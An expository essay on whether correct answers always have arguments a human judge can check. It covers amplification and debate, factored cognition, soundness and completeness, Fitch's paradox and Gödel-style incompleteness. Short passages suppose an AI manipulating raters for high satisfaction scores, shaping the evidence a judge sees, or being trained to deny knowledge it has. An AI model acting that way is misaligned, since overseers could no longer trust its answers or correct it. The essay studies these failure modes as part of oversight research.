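# Does every correct answer have an argument that a human can check?

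## The assumption that correct answers come with checkable arguments

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to check in full. Two well-known proposals, amplification and debate, rely on the premise that a correct answer to a hard question has an argument made of small steps, each of which a person can verify even if nobody could judge the answer as a whole. This would allow people to supervise systems far more capable than themselves. But if the premise fails for some class of questions, these methods will reject correct answers in that class or train systems not to give them.

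### Why training needs a judge

Developers train an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting the system towards those that score well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by the source of this training signal. For a game of Go, a program can work out who won. For labelling images or driving well, people supply the signal by demonstrating the task or judging attempts at it. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A single person cannot do these tasks or understand them well enough to judge how well a machine does them. Waiting for results is possible but slow. For example, data on the long-term health of a transit system take about ten years to arrive.

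In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described a similar ladder and compared its lower rungs to two classes of problem in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Tasks a person can demonstrate are like problems in P, whose answers a computer can find quickly. Tasks a person can judge but not demonstrate, such as steering a robot through a backflip, are like problems in NP, whose answers a computer can check quickly. Above both are answers with flaws too subtle for the person to notice without help.

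In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) credit much of the recent progress in AI to tasks with automatic checks, such as numerical answers, formal proofs and test cases for code. Their example of a task without such a check is a research project in quantitative social science, which involves dozens of choices with several defensible options, along with rules that nobody writes down. One unwritten rule is that an AI agent should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build its paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to tell from the finished paper whether the agent had done so.

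*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that human raters who cannot follow a response may mark it down although it is correct, or mark up a wrong one that looks convincing. Developers can also score something easier, such as how satisfied users say they are, but Christiano and colleagues warned that a system trained hard on reported satisfaction might learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

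### Argument trees

Amplification and debate both try to help the judge by cutting the answer into pieces. The judge here is the person who decides whether to accept an answer, or a weaker AI model that stands in for that person. An argument tree is a claim split into subclaims, and those into further subclaims, until the judge can check each one directly. The claim at the top is the root, and the subclaims at the bottom are the leaves. A small tree about a commuter looks like this:

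- **Root:** someone who leaves the office at 5:10 will catch the 6:00 train.
  - The train leaves at 6:00 today. *(leaf)*
  - The commuter will be on the platform by 5:50.
    - The walk to the bus stop takes five minutes. *(leaf)*
    - A bus leaves that stop at 5:20. *(leaf)*
    - The ride to the station takes 25 minutes. *(leaf)*
    - The walk from the bus to the platform takes five minutes. *(leaf)*

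The judge checks a leaf against the world, using the departure board, the bus timetable or a map. To check a step, the judge assumes the subclaims are true and asks whether the claim above them follows. Given the subclaims, for example, the judge can confirm without consulting a timetable that a commuter who reaches the stop at 5:15 is in time for the 5:20 bus, arrives at the station at 5:45 and is on the platform at 5:50, and the step above this one is even easier to check.

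Which subclaims count as leaves depends on the judge. Someone who distrusts bus timetables at rush hour will want the 25-minute figure split further, perhaps into the arrival times of the last ten weekday buses. The rule for combining subclaims can also vary. The commuter's argument needs every leaf to be true, but Li and colleagues describe a statistical assumption that a judge would accept if most correct published papers supported it, so that step is a majority vote. They require only that the rule return the right answer whenever all the subanswers are right.

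### Amplification and debate

In amplification, a human answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the system in training. The human splits the question into subquestions, the copies answer those, and the human combines the subanswers. The system then learns to predict what this team would have answered, so the copies in the next team are a little better. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the method with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. The human might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness then splits into likely ridership, waiting times and how often the service will break down, and the question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Combining the subanswers takes value judgements, such as how to weigh present costs against distant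 ones, and Christiano and colleagues hope that the system will learn those as well. Training discards the tree of subquestions, so the finished system may reach its answers by a quite different route.

In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge. In the basic version that Irving and colleagues describe, both systems see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, the judge picks a winner, and each system is trained to win. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of the passport, but can weigh the point once a debater raises it. After training, the system can answer questions without holding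 a debate. Researchers also use "debate" for a technique in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two because only the first has a judge whom the debaters must convince.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The two methods rely on argument trees in different ways, as AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained in a 2020 comment on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. "Factored cognition" is the idea of solving a problem through many small, separate pieces of thinking. Shah distinguished two hypotheses about how much can be solved this way.

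The strong factored cognition hypothesis is that, for any question, an unaided human can either answer it correctly straight away or split it into subquestions and combine the subanswers into the right answer.

The weak factored cognition hypothesis concerns what exists. It has four clauses:

1. For any question with a correct answer, there is a tree of decompositions that argues for that answer.
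2. At each leaf of the tree, a human can verify that the leaf's answer is correct.
3. At each node above the leaves, a human can verify the node's answer on the assumption that the subanswers are correct.
4. The human never verifies an incorrect answer when the subanswers are correct.

Under clauses 1 to 3, each question has one good tree. Shah put the fourth clause in brackets, as a proviso, but it has the widest scope because it covers every split that anyone might show the human, including those a clever opponent designed to mislead.

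Amplification needs the strong hypothesis because a human splits the question into subquestions. If a question can be answered only through an odd split that the human would never think of, the team gets it wrong and the system learns the wrong answer. Debate needs only the weak hypothesis, plus the assumption that the debaters are powerful enough to find the tree, so it requires less of the human and more of the AI. At a leaf, the honest debater states the answer for the judge to verify. At any higher node, the debater lists the subquestions with their answers and claims that the main answer follows. The gap between the two hypotheses resembles the one between P and NP. A person may be able to follow a proof that depends on an ingenious lemma but have had no chance of inventing the lemma. With unlimited time the gap would close, since one could try every possible split. Shah noted that whether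 this counts depends on how one thinks about computational budgets.

The original experiments on amplification provide little evidence about whether the strong hypothesis is true. Christiano and colleagues trained systems on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hard-coded algorithm in place of a human to split up the problems. Amplification learned each task from between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that algorithm, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. So the method can work when somebody already knows how to split the problem. Christiano and colleagues wrote that these experiments did not show whether humans can split up interesting real-world tasks, and their case that humans can rests largely on an analogy with organisations, which often outperform individuals. They assumed less than Shah's strong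 hypothesis does, only that subanswers help at all, so that a team beats a single copy. But that kind of improvement can level off well short of the correct answer.

### Completeness and soundness

Computer scientists judge a checking procedure by two properties, completeness and soundness. Li and colleagues define them for a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob looks for flaws in it. The debate is complete if, whenever the claim is correct, Alice can win by splitting every claim honestly and correctly, no matter what Bob does. It is sound if, whenever the claim is incorrect, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by honestly following the rules, no matter what Alice does. Theorists differ over how powerful an adversary the definitions should cover. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) requires both properties only against adversaries with limited time and queries, while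 the earlier definitions it adapts allow adversaries unlimited computing power.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A judge can avoid accepting any wrong answers by rejecting everything, or avoid rejecting any right answers by accepting everything.

Shah's weak hypothesis implies both soundness and completeness. Soundness follows from clause 4. Suppose a judge has verified every leaf and every step of a tree. A leaf has no subanswers that could be wrong, so by clause 4 the judge would have verified it only if it was correct. The claims one level up then rest on correct subanswers, so they are correct too, and so on up to the root. A wrong answer therefore never has a fully verified tree. Completeness follows from clauses 1 to 3, which give every correct answer a tree that passes.

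Asking whether every correct answer has an argument that a human can check is asking about completeness. A judge whom nobody can fool may still reject correct answers because they lack such an argument.

Theorems about debate do not settle the matter, because they assume that the tree exists. Li and colleagues prove their protocol complete for problems that split, level by level, into subproblems of a suitable kind, so the choice of problems in effect assumes the weak hypothesis. Their definitions also allow the combining rule to reject a correct split that is hard to verify, so long as it accepts most of the obviously valid ones. That seems sensible with human judges, but it can exclude correct answers. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), from the year before, has a related gap. Its completeness guarantee, unlike its soundness guarantee, requires stable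 arguments, which are roughly those whose conclusion survives small errors in the subanswers. If the defending side knows only an unstable argument, the judge still won't accept a wrong answer, but may be unable to reach the right one even when both debaters know it.

Failing to accept a correct answer because it lacks a checkable argument can look harmless. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. They think honest ignorance is fine but successful lies could be disastrous, and that people may not want answers nobody can explain, even from stronger systems. This is reasonable as long as the judge can return a verdict of "not established". It is not reasonable if the judge has to choose between two rival answers, because a wrong answer then wins when the correct one loses for lack of an argument,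 and a failure of completeness becomes a failure of soundness. Even with the third verdict available, training rewards a system for the answers it can defend, which may be far fewer than the correct answers it could give.

### Four conditions on the tree

The claim that an answer "has an argument tree" combines several claims, each of which can be false on its own. The first is that the tree exists. Demski thought it obvious that some correct answers have no tree, such as the answer to what Plato had for lunch on a certain day.

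A tree can also be too big to read in full. If every claim splits into three, a tree twenty levels deep has about 3.5 billion leaves. Debate follows only a single path from root to leaf, so for debate the depth matters more than the number of leaves. Shah's wording puts no limit on depth. He later wrote that the hypothesis should probably require a finite tree, and that debates of limited length would need a stronger version, in which every question has a verifiable tree no deeper than some fixed number N. He called that version "presumably not true".

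Someone also has to find the tree. Christiano and colleagues point out that a trained system may learn heuristics that treat a problem as a whole, since solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient. To defend an answer it reached this way, the system would have to construct an argument that it didn't use to reach the answer. There is no guarantee that it can, or that constructing the argument would be easier than finding the answer.

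The remaining condition is that the judge evaluates the steps correctly. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to one inference about "functors". They agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, and they disagree only about whether the free functor is therefore unique. A judge with no idea what a functor is can still see that it follows. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and they called it an empirical question whether human judges are good enough. A judge who rejects a valid step because the words are unfamiliar violates clause 3, and a correct answer fails despite its good argument. Accepting an invalid step violates clause 4, and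 then even a fully verified tree doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. Because Shah's clauses refer to what "a human" can verify without specifying which human, the same answer may have a tree that a mathematician can verify but none that a juror can.

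## What "correct" can mean, and truths that leave no evidence

The weak factored cognition hypothesis covers every question "with a correct answer", so whether it holds depends on what "correct" means. Shah and Demski argued about the hypothesis for some time before it became clear that they meant different things by "correct".

### Plato's lunch

Demski's essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, proposed a form of debate that rests on the assumption that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it. Shah replied that this assumption, together with debaters able to find the defeaters, implied the weak hypothesis. He built the tree by starting with the correct answer, adding the best objection to it, then the best reply to that objection, and continuing until nobody had anything left to say. Demski thought that an assumption about bad arguments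 could not establish so much about correct answers, and said Shah was "essentially conflating 'answer' with 'argument'". A correct answer might have no convincing argument behind it, and a debater who only stated it could fairly lose to an opponent who pointed out the lack of support.

Demski's example was what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose that both men existed and met, that Plato ate fish, and that no argument can now establish this. Shah's tree would consist of claims about objections, replies and concessions, which have little bearing on what Plato ate. A bigger tree would not help, because neither the judge nor the debaters have the information. Demski used the example mainly to argue that his own assumption did not imply the weak hypothesis.

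Shah agreed that debate would never produce the answer "fish". He defined a correct answer as the one people would want AI systems to give if they knew everything the systems know or, alternatively, as what humans would justifiably believe given plenty of time to reflect. "Fish" is not correct by either definition, because the AI systems have no reason to believe it. The correct answer is that current information does not settle the question, or that the best anyone can do is guess from the typical diet of an ancient Greek.

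Demski replied that "correct" was too unclear, and tried two more definitions. An answer might count as correct if it has an honest argument that gives a human enough information to be convinced, or if HCH would give it. HCH is an idealised version of amplification in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who get help from further copies, and so on. Demski thought either definition would make the hypothesis uninteresting. He also doubted that his form of debate could defend every answer HCH could work out, since some depend on enormous computations and their advocate might be unable to give the judge enough reason to believe them.

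After rereading the thread, Shah decided that he had misdescribed his own usage. He had been treating an honest answer throughout as one backed by arguments that eventually have no defeaters. He still found this an interesting theoretical exercise but accepted that it did not correspond to reality. They largely agreed by the end, and Demski summarized Shah as conceding that the assumption about defeaters does not seem to imply the weak hypothesis.

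### Five definitions

The exchange leaves five candidate meanings of "correct", counting Demski's definition in terms of a convincing argument and Shah's in terms of defeaters as one. These five meanings lead to different answers about Plato's lunch and to quite different versions of the weak hypothesis.

| "Correct" means | Answer to the lunch question | The weak hypothesis is then |
|---|---|---|
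| True | Fish | False |
| What a human would justifiably believe after long reflection | "This cannot be known", or a guess | Substantive |
| What people would want the AI to say if they knew all it knows | The same, unless the AI knows more than it can show | Substantive, and doubtful |
| What HCH would answer | "This cannot be known", or a guess | Trivial except for clause 4 |
| What survives every challenge | "This cannot be known", if that survives | Close to trivial |

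If "correct" means true, the lunch example alone refutes the hypothesis, because the hypothesis covers every question. Limiting it to questions whose answers have left enough evidence would avoid the counterexample, but would require identifying those questions, which is most of what the hypothesis was supposed to settle.

Under the definition in terms of reflection, the hypothesis is that people could lay out in small, verifiable steps anything they could justifiably come to believe. That might be wrong, because an experienced doctor may be justified in trusting an impression that she cannot break into parts. If "justifiably" just means "on the basis of a checkable argument", the hypothesis is true by definition, so it has content only to the extent that a belief can be justified in some other way.

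The definition based on what the AI knows is the most important one for oversight, because these methods are meant to draw out knowledge that the judge lacks. It is also the most demanding, since it requires a system to be able to show a person everything it knows that the person would want to hear. Shah would have preferred to speak of an AI accurately reporting its beliefs, but he saw no easy way to define what an AI believes. Without such a definition, this form of the hypothesis is hard even to test.

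People produce an HCH answer by splitting up questions, so the answer comes with a tree of those splits. Clauses 1 to 3 of the hypothesis therefore hold almost automatically, provided that a person who reads the tree accepts the same steps as the people who built it. Clause 4 does not, since it also covers misleading splits that HCH would never produce. This definition of "correct" gives up much of debate's advantage over amplification, because it excludes answers that depend on a split no person would think of. It also counts any mistake HCH makes as correct.

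If a correct answer is defined as one that survives every challenge, then correct answers almost automatically have arguments. But the definition doesn't guarantee that any answer is correct. Demski himself cautiously guessed that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could find a convincing objection to any claim at all. If so, no answer is correct in this sense, and the hypothesis is true only because there are no correct answers for it to apply to.

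### "This cannot be known" as the correct answer

Shah's treatment of the lunch question is appealing because people often want to hear that a question has no answer on present evidence, and a debater can defend that position. If the opponent disagrees, the debater challenges them to do better, and an opponent who says "fish" has no evidence to offer. Shah argued that if both sides play optimally, the opponent's failure to make a better argument is evidence that none exists. The judge can then accept "this cannot be known" without reading everything written about Plato.

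But the judge is relying heavily on the opponent. "Nothing we have settles this" is a claim about all the available evidence, and it does not split into leaves that a person can check. The judge can confirm that one document doesn't mention the lunch, but can't check every document. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* includes a dispute about a very similar leaf. Shah's tree of objections and replies requires the judge to accept that a given objection is the best one available, and Demski asked how a human could verify that. Shah answered by defining a version of the hypothesis that automatically counts such leaves as verified, because they are true whenever the debaters play optimally. Real debaters do not play optimally, and the judge can't tell a debater who overlooked a letter in an archive from one who had no letter to find. The judge therefore learns only that nobody in this debate found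 a better argument.

The reply is weaker when an AI knows something it cannot justify. Suppose a model has correctly inferred from a vast number of ancient texts that Plato ate fish, but cannot trace the conclusion to anything it could show the judge. It says "fish", its opponent says "this cannot be known", and the opponent wins. That is the wrong result if "correct" means what people would want to hear if they knew all that the AI knows, though it may be the right one if "correct" means what a human would justifiably believe after long reflection. Shah noticed that his two definitions give different results on questions like this, such as how an AI experiences the colour red, and he set such questions aside. That is hard to do in practice, because the judge sees the same debate whether nobody knows the answer or only the AI does. Training on the judge's verdicts would therefore reward the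 AI for denying knowledge that it has.

### Truth and warranted assertion

Shah's reply also has the odd consequence that the correct answer changes over time, even though what Plato ate stays the same. On the afternoon of the lunch, Plato could have told anybody who asked, and "fish" would have been correct by any of the five definitions. Now the correct answer is "this cannot be known". If an archaeologist digs up a reliable letter about the meal, the correct answer will be "fish" again.

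Philosophers describe this as the difference between whether a statement is true and whether a speaker has warrant, or good enough grounds, to assert it. Grounds can disappear or turn up later without changing whether a statement about a particular day in the past is true. All of the five definitions except plain truth tie correctness to grounds of some sort.

False statements can be warranted too. Suppose the letter is an excellent forgery and records that Plato ate bread for lunch. The judge can check that the letter exists, that the handwriting matches and that the ink is the right age. Nobody can then successfully challenge "Plato ate bread", although it is false. If "correct" means warranted, a judge who accepts it has not broken clause 4, under which the human never verifies an incorrect answer from correct subanswers. Requiring warrant instead of truth therefore makes completeness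 easier to achieve but weakens soundness, which no longer rules out false answers that have good evidence behind them. That is a serious loss if the AI under supervision can influence what evidence the judge sees.

Anti-realists in the tradition of the philosopher Michael Dummett hold that a statement can be true only if someone could, in principle, recognise that it is. Tennant (2002) gives the reasoning behind this view in *Victor Vanquished*. A person can know that a sentence is true only on the basis of a warrant, which is something finite that people can in principle survey and recognise as a warrant. A finite argument tree with checkable leaves fits that description well. If every truth had such a warrant, the weak hypothesis would have a good chance of being right about true answers, at least for an idealised judge.

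Timothy Williamson, who has written some of the main criticisms of anti-realism, recalls in *Tennant's troubles* (2009) that it was always one side of the discussion at Oxford when he studied there between 1973 and 1980. Its supporters held that all truths are knowable, but not that people know them all. Nobody mentioned an argument, already in print, that if all truths are knowable, then people already know them all.

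### Fitch's argument

The logician Frederic Fitch published the argument in 1963. He learned it from an anonymous referee's 1945 report on his work, and in 2005 researchers identified the referee as Alonzo Church. The version below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), with its steps slightly rearranged.

Write Kp for "someone at some time knows that p", ◇ for "it is possible that" and □ for "it is necessary that". The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and". The proof uses four principles:

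- Anyone who knows a conjunction knows both of its parts.
- If someone knows something, it is true.
- Whatever logic proves without assumptions is necessary.
- If it is necessary that something is false, then it is not possible.

Consider a truth that nobody ever knows. The number of hairs in Plato's beard on the day of the lunch was either even or odd, and presumably nobody counted. Suppose it was even, and let p be the statement that it was even.

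1. **p ∧ ¬Kp.** The number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was. This is the assumption.
2. **K(p ∧ ¬Kp).** Suppose, for the sake of argument, that someone knows line 1.
3. **Kp ∧ K¬Kp.** By the principle about conjunctions, someone knows that the number was even, and also knows that nobody ever knows this.
4. **Kp ∧ ¬Kp.** Whatever anyone knows is true, so nobody ever knows that the number was even. But someone does, according to the other half of the line. This is a contradiction.
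5. **¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp).** The supposition in line 2 is therefore false. Nobody knows line 1.
6. **□¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp).** Lines 2 to 5 made no use of the assumption in line 1, only of logic and the principles about knowledge. So line 5 is necessary.
7. **¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp).** It is impossible for anyone to know line 1.

Line 1 is true by assumption, and nobody could know it. So if there is a truth that nobody ever knows, there is also a truth that nobody can know. In the example, someone could have counted the hairs, but then it would have been false that nobody ever knows the number.

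This result is a problem for anti-realists, because it means their moderate claim that every truth is knowable implies an absurd one. If every truth is knowable, no statement like line 1 can be true, so there is no truth that nobody ever knows. In classical logic it follows that for every truth, someone at some time knows it.

### Replies to Fitch

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still do not agree on where the proof goes wrong, or whether it does. Williamson thinks the proof is an embarrassment for anti-realists rather than a paradox, because they had overlooked a simple counterexample.

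In 1982 he nevertheless pointed out a way for them to avoid the absurd conclusion that every truth is known at some time. The proof establishes that there is no truth that nobody ever knows. Reaching that conclusion takes a further step, from "it is not the case that nobody ever knows p" to "somebody knows p". Intuitionistic logic does not allow that step, because it does not let us prove that something exists just by refuting the claim that nothing does. An anti-realist who adopts this logic can still admit to ignorance, by denying that people come to know every truth while also denying that there is any unknown truth. These two denials are consistent in intuitionistic logic, though they contradict each other in classical logic.

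This response works better for mathematics than for facts such as whether the number of hairs in a beard was even. Intuitionists who accept that all truths are knowable must still accept that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false. Suppose nobody ever knows whether the number was even. Then "it was even" and "it was not even" are both false, which is a contradiction. To avoid it, intuitionists have to deny that there is any statement that people never know to be true or false. They can soften this by saying that people do not decide every statement, which is consistent in their logic. Jonathan Kvanvig asked why anyone should prefer these reworded admissions of ignorance to the ordinary ones. Dummett came to welcome the intuitionistic consequences.

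Earlier, in a short article of 2001, Dummett had applied the principle of knowability only to basic statements, those without logical structure, and built up the truth of compound statements from their parts. "The number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was" is compound, so the principle does not require that anyone could know it, only that someone could have known that the number was even. Tennant objected that the restricted principle covers no compound truths, even those that people plainly can know. It also leaves anti-realists without their best argument against classical logic in arithmetic. A classical mathematician will grant that the basic truths of arithmetic are knowable, since anybody can calculate them, and will go on reasoning classically about the rest.

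Tennant prefers to exclude only statements that are logically impossible to know. He calls a statement Cartesian if supposing that somebody knows it leads to no contradiction, and he holds that all Cartesian truths are knowable. Michael Hand and Kvanvig objected that the only reason for this restriction was to avoid Fitch's argument. Tennant replied that the restriction doesn't settle the interesting disagreement with realists. Realists think that some truths are unknowable because of their subject matter, and a truth that is unknowable because of its logical form doesn't support this view.

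Williamson then looked for a Cartesian statement that still causes trouble. Suppose a fragment of Roman pottery lies at a certain spot and nobody ever knows it is there. Consider the statement "there is a fragment there, and if anyone ever knows that there is, the number of books now on my desk is even." The second half is true because nobody ever does know. If the whole statement is knowable, there is a possible situation in which someone knows it. In that situation someone knows about the fragment, so the number is even. But the statement refers to the number of books actually on the desk, and a number that is even in one situation is even in all of them, so the number is even. The same argument with "odd" shows that it is also odd. Tennant answered that one of the two statements must fail his test. If there are 13 books, anyone who knew the "even" version would be committed to 13 being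 even, so nobody can consistently know it.

The philosophers Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno derived a contradiction from more ordinary statements. They assumed that anti-realists also accept two principles. One is the converse principle, that whatever can be known is true. The other is that whenever someone knows something, someone knows that they know it. Suppose again that the number of hairs was even and that nobody ever knows it. Since all Cartesian truths are knowable, someone could know it, and then someone would also know that someone knows it. So it is possible to know that someone knows that the number was even. By the converse principle, someone does know it, which contradicts the supposition. Anti-realists could give up the second assumption, but Brogaard and Salerno have other versions of the argument that do not need it.

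Dorothy Edgington proposed that a truth p about the actual situation counts as knowable if, in some possible situation, somebody knows that p is true in the actual one. People can know things about situations other than their own, as when someone who has not had a tooth pulled knows that it would hurt. Similarly, somebody who did count the hairs might know that, in the situation where nobody counted, the number was even and nobody ever knows it. Williamson objected that such a person could not think about our situation in particular, because by "actually" they mean their own situation and nothing that happens in ours affects them. In *Possible knowledge of unknown truth* (2010), Edgington answered these objections and defended the idea for cases where the possible knower's situation shares the relevant causal history with the actual one. In *Counterfactual knowability revisited* (2021), Schlöder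 argued that a refined account of counterfactual knowledge, based on possible courses of inquiry, avoids Williamson's objection.

### A judge in place of "someone"

None of these replies would help with the example of Plato's lunch. Fitch's K covers knowledge by anyone at any time, and Plato presumably knew what he was eating. "Plato ate fish" was therefore knowable, and an anti-realist who counts past observers has no difficulty with it. The statement is basic in Dummett's sense and Cartesian in Tennant's, and one of Edgington's possible knowers could have seen Plato eat. But a judge who has to check an argument today still cannot establish it. Even a fully satisfying answer to Fitch would leave the weak hypothesis false for "correct" in the sense of true.

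Fitch's argument is also harder to resist when it is about a particular judge. An intuitionist can deny that there are truths nobody ever knows, but it would be very strange to deny that there are truths a given judge never checks. Let Vp mean that the judge at some time verifies p. A judge who verifies a conjunction verifies both parts, and if the weak hypothesis holds and "correct" means true, the judge verifies only truths. The proof used no other principles about knowledge, so the same seven lines are valid with V in place of K. Therefore, for every truth the judge never verifies, there is another the judge cannot verify.

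A defender of the hypothesis could borrow Hand's reply to Fitch, that a method of verification can exist even if nobody can carry it out. Perhaps a tree exists for "the number was even, and the judge never verifies that it was", although the judge would make its conclusion false by working through it. But such a tree is useless for oversight, because the judge has to do the checking.

Statements of Fitch's kind are contrived, and an overseer loses little by being unable to check them. Missing evidence is a much more common problem. If an AI agent worked on a server whose logs no longer exist, and nothing else recorded what it did, the judge can't check claims about what it did, just as no one can check claims about Plato's lunch.

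## True statements with no proof, or none of usable length

Some true mathematical statements have no proof from the principles that a given judge accepts, and others have only proofs that are far too long to read. Yet if the weak hypothesis holds anywhere, it should hold in mathematics. The evidence for a mathematical fact can't be lost, as the evidence about Plato's lunch was. Whether an equation has a whole-number solution, for example, depends only on definitions that anyone can look up, and mathematicians have long practice in breaking arguments into steps that a stranger can check.

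### What Gödel's theorem shows

A formal system is a precise language with axioms and rules of inference, exact enough for a computer to check whether a given text is a proof. Such a proof is an argument tree in its strictest form, with axioms as leaves and one application of a rule at each step. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that every formal system that includes basic arithmetic is incomplete if it is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Some true statement about whole numbers then has no proof in the system. (Gödel's own proof needed a slightly stronger condition, which J. Barkley Rosser weakened to consistency in 1936.)

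One way to see why uses Alan Turing's result of 1936 that no method can work out, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop. Let F be a consistent formal system, and suppose that it proved every true statement of the form "program P never stops". The following method would then work for any P:

1. Run P for one more step. If it stops, answer "it stops".
2. Otherwise take the next text on a list of all possible texts, and check whether it is a proof in F that P never stops. If it is, answer "it never stops".
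3. Go back to line 1.

Either P stops or F has a proof that it doesn't, so the method always reaches an answer. The answer is also right, because if P stops, F can prove this from the record of its run, and a consistent F cannot also prove that P never stops. But Turing showed that no method can correctly decide whether every program stops, so some program runs for ever without F having a proof that it does.

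Gödel's theorem shows that some truths can't be proved in a particular formal system F. It doesn't show that any truth is beyond all proof, though people often take it to. Gödel's example, G, amounts to "G has no proof in F". If F is consistent, G is true, and anyone who accepts that F is consistent can prove G. Adding "F is consistent" to F's axioms gives a stronger system that proves G but has an unprovable statement of its own. Nobody knows whether there is a truth of arithmetic that people could never prove by any means they might come to accept.

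Whether the weak hypothesis holds depends largely on how the judge decides what counts as a leaf. If a computer could list every basic principle the judge would ever accept, and those principles are consistent and include arithmetic, then Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that some correct answers have no tree. A judge who can come to accept new axioms avoids this limit, but needs some reason to trust them. For example, the judge might accept as a leaf the statement that the original principles are consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, those principles cannot prove this statement, so the reason for accepting it has to come from outside them.

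G is contrived, but some unprovable statements are ordinary mathematics. One example begins with 4, written as 2². Replacing each 2 with a 3, including the one in the exponent, and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26. Writing 26 using powers of 3, replacing each 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 again gives 41. The next terms are 60 and 83. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that a sequence built this way always reaches 0, whatever the starting number. Starting from 4, the number of steps needed has about 121 million digits. Goodstein's proof is short, but it uses infinite numbers. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that his theorem cannot be proved from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

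### Chaitin's theorem

In the early 1970s, Gregory Chaitin found a version of incompleteness that makes unprovable truths look common. For a fixed programming language and a string s of zeros and ones, K(s) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s and stops. A string of a million zeros has a small K because a short program can print it, while a string from a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million.

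Chaitin proved that for every consistent system F with enough arithmetic there is a number L such that F cannot prove "K(s) > L" for any string s, where K(s) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s. Consider a program that searches the proofs in F until it finds one of a statement of the form "K(s) > L", then prints that s and stops. The program has to contain the rules of F, which take some fixed number of bits, say 10,000, and the number L, which takes only about log₂ L bits. If L is 11,000, the whole program is little more than 10,000 bits long. If it found a proof, it would print s, so s would have a program shorter than L bits and "K(s) > L" would be false. F could also prove that the statement is false, using a record of the program's run. F would then be inconsistent, so a consistent F contains no such proof.

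Yet the unprovable statement, K(s) > L, is true of nearly all strings. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits, so fewer than 2^(L+1) strings have K(s) ≤ L. Someone who tosses a coin L + 21 times has less than one chance in a million of producing one of those strings. Anyone who watched the tosses therefore has an excellent reason to believe that K(s) > L for the result, but the reason is probabilistic, and F cannot prove it.

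In *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998), the philosopher Panu Raatikainen argued that L does not measure how much information the axioms of F contain, because the value of L depends heavily on the arbitrary choice of programming language.

### Proofs that are too long in one system and short in another

In a short note in 1936, Gödel stated that a stronger system can prove new statements and also greatly shorten the proofs of old ones. For every computable function f, some statements provable in both systems have no proof in the weaker system of length f(n) or less, where n is the length of the shortest proof in the stronger one.

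A variation on G gives a simple example. Let S be the statement "S has no proof in F with fewer than 10^100 symbols".

1. Suppose S did have such a proof. F could check it and so prove that S is false. F would then prove both S and its negation, and would be inconsistent.
2. So if F is consistent, S is true.
3. There are only finitely many texts with fewer than 10^100 symbols. F can therefore prove S by going through them all and confirming that none is a proof of S.
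4. Since S is true, every proof of it in F has at least 10^100 symbols. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

Lines 1 and 2 prove S for anyone who accepts that F is consistent. With that as an extra axiom, a fully formal proof would be of manageable length. Whether a correct answer has a usable argument can therefore depend on which leaves the judge accepts, even when an argument exists either way. The example also supports Shah's guess that no fixed depth N is enough for every question. A tree of limited depth, with a limited number of branches at each node and nodes short enough to read, can hold only so many symbols, and any number can replace 10^100 in S.

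### Certificates

Complexity theory has a stricter standard for when a proof is too long. An algorithm counts as fast if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of the input, such as n² or n³. A text counts as short by the same standard. In these terms:

- **P** is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast algorithm can answer.
- **NP** is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate. This is a text that a fast checker accepts, and when the answer is "no" there is no text that the checker accepts.
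- **coNP** is the class of questions for which every "no" has a certificate of this kind.

A number's factors prove that it is composite. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that 2^67 − 1 is composite, but he did not find its factors. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience of mathematicians that 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 equals that number. Finding those factors was very hard, but anyone who can multiply can check them.

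Whether a logical formula has a solution is a question that matters more for the theory. The formula (a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) has one, because setting both a and b to "true" makes every bracket true. Those two values are a certificate. If we add a fourth bracket, (not a or not b), the formula no longer has a solution, and no single pair of values can show this. Trying all four combinations does show it, but a formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

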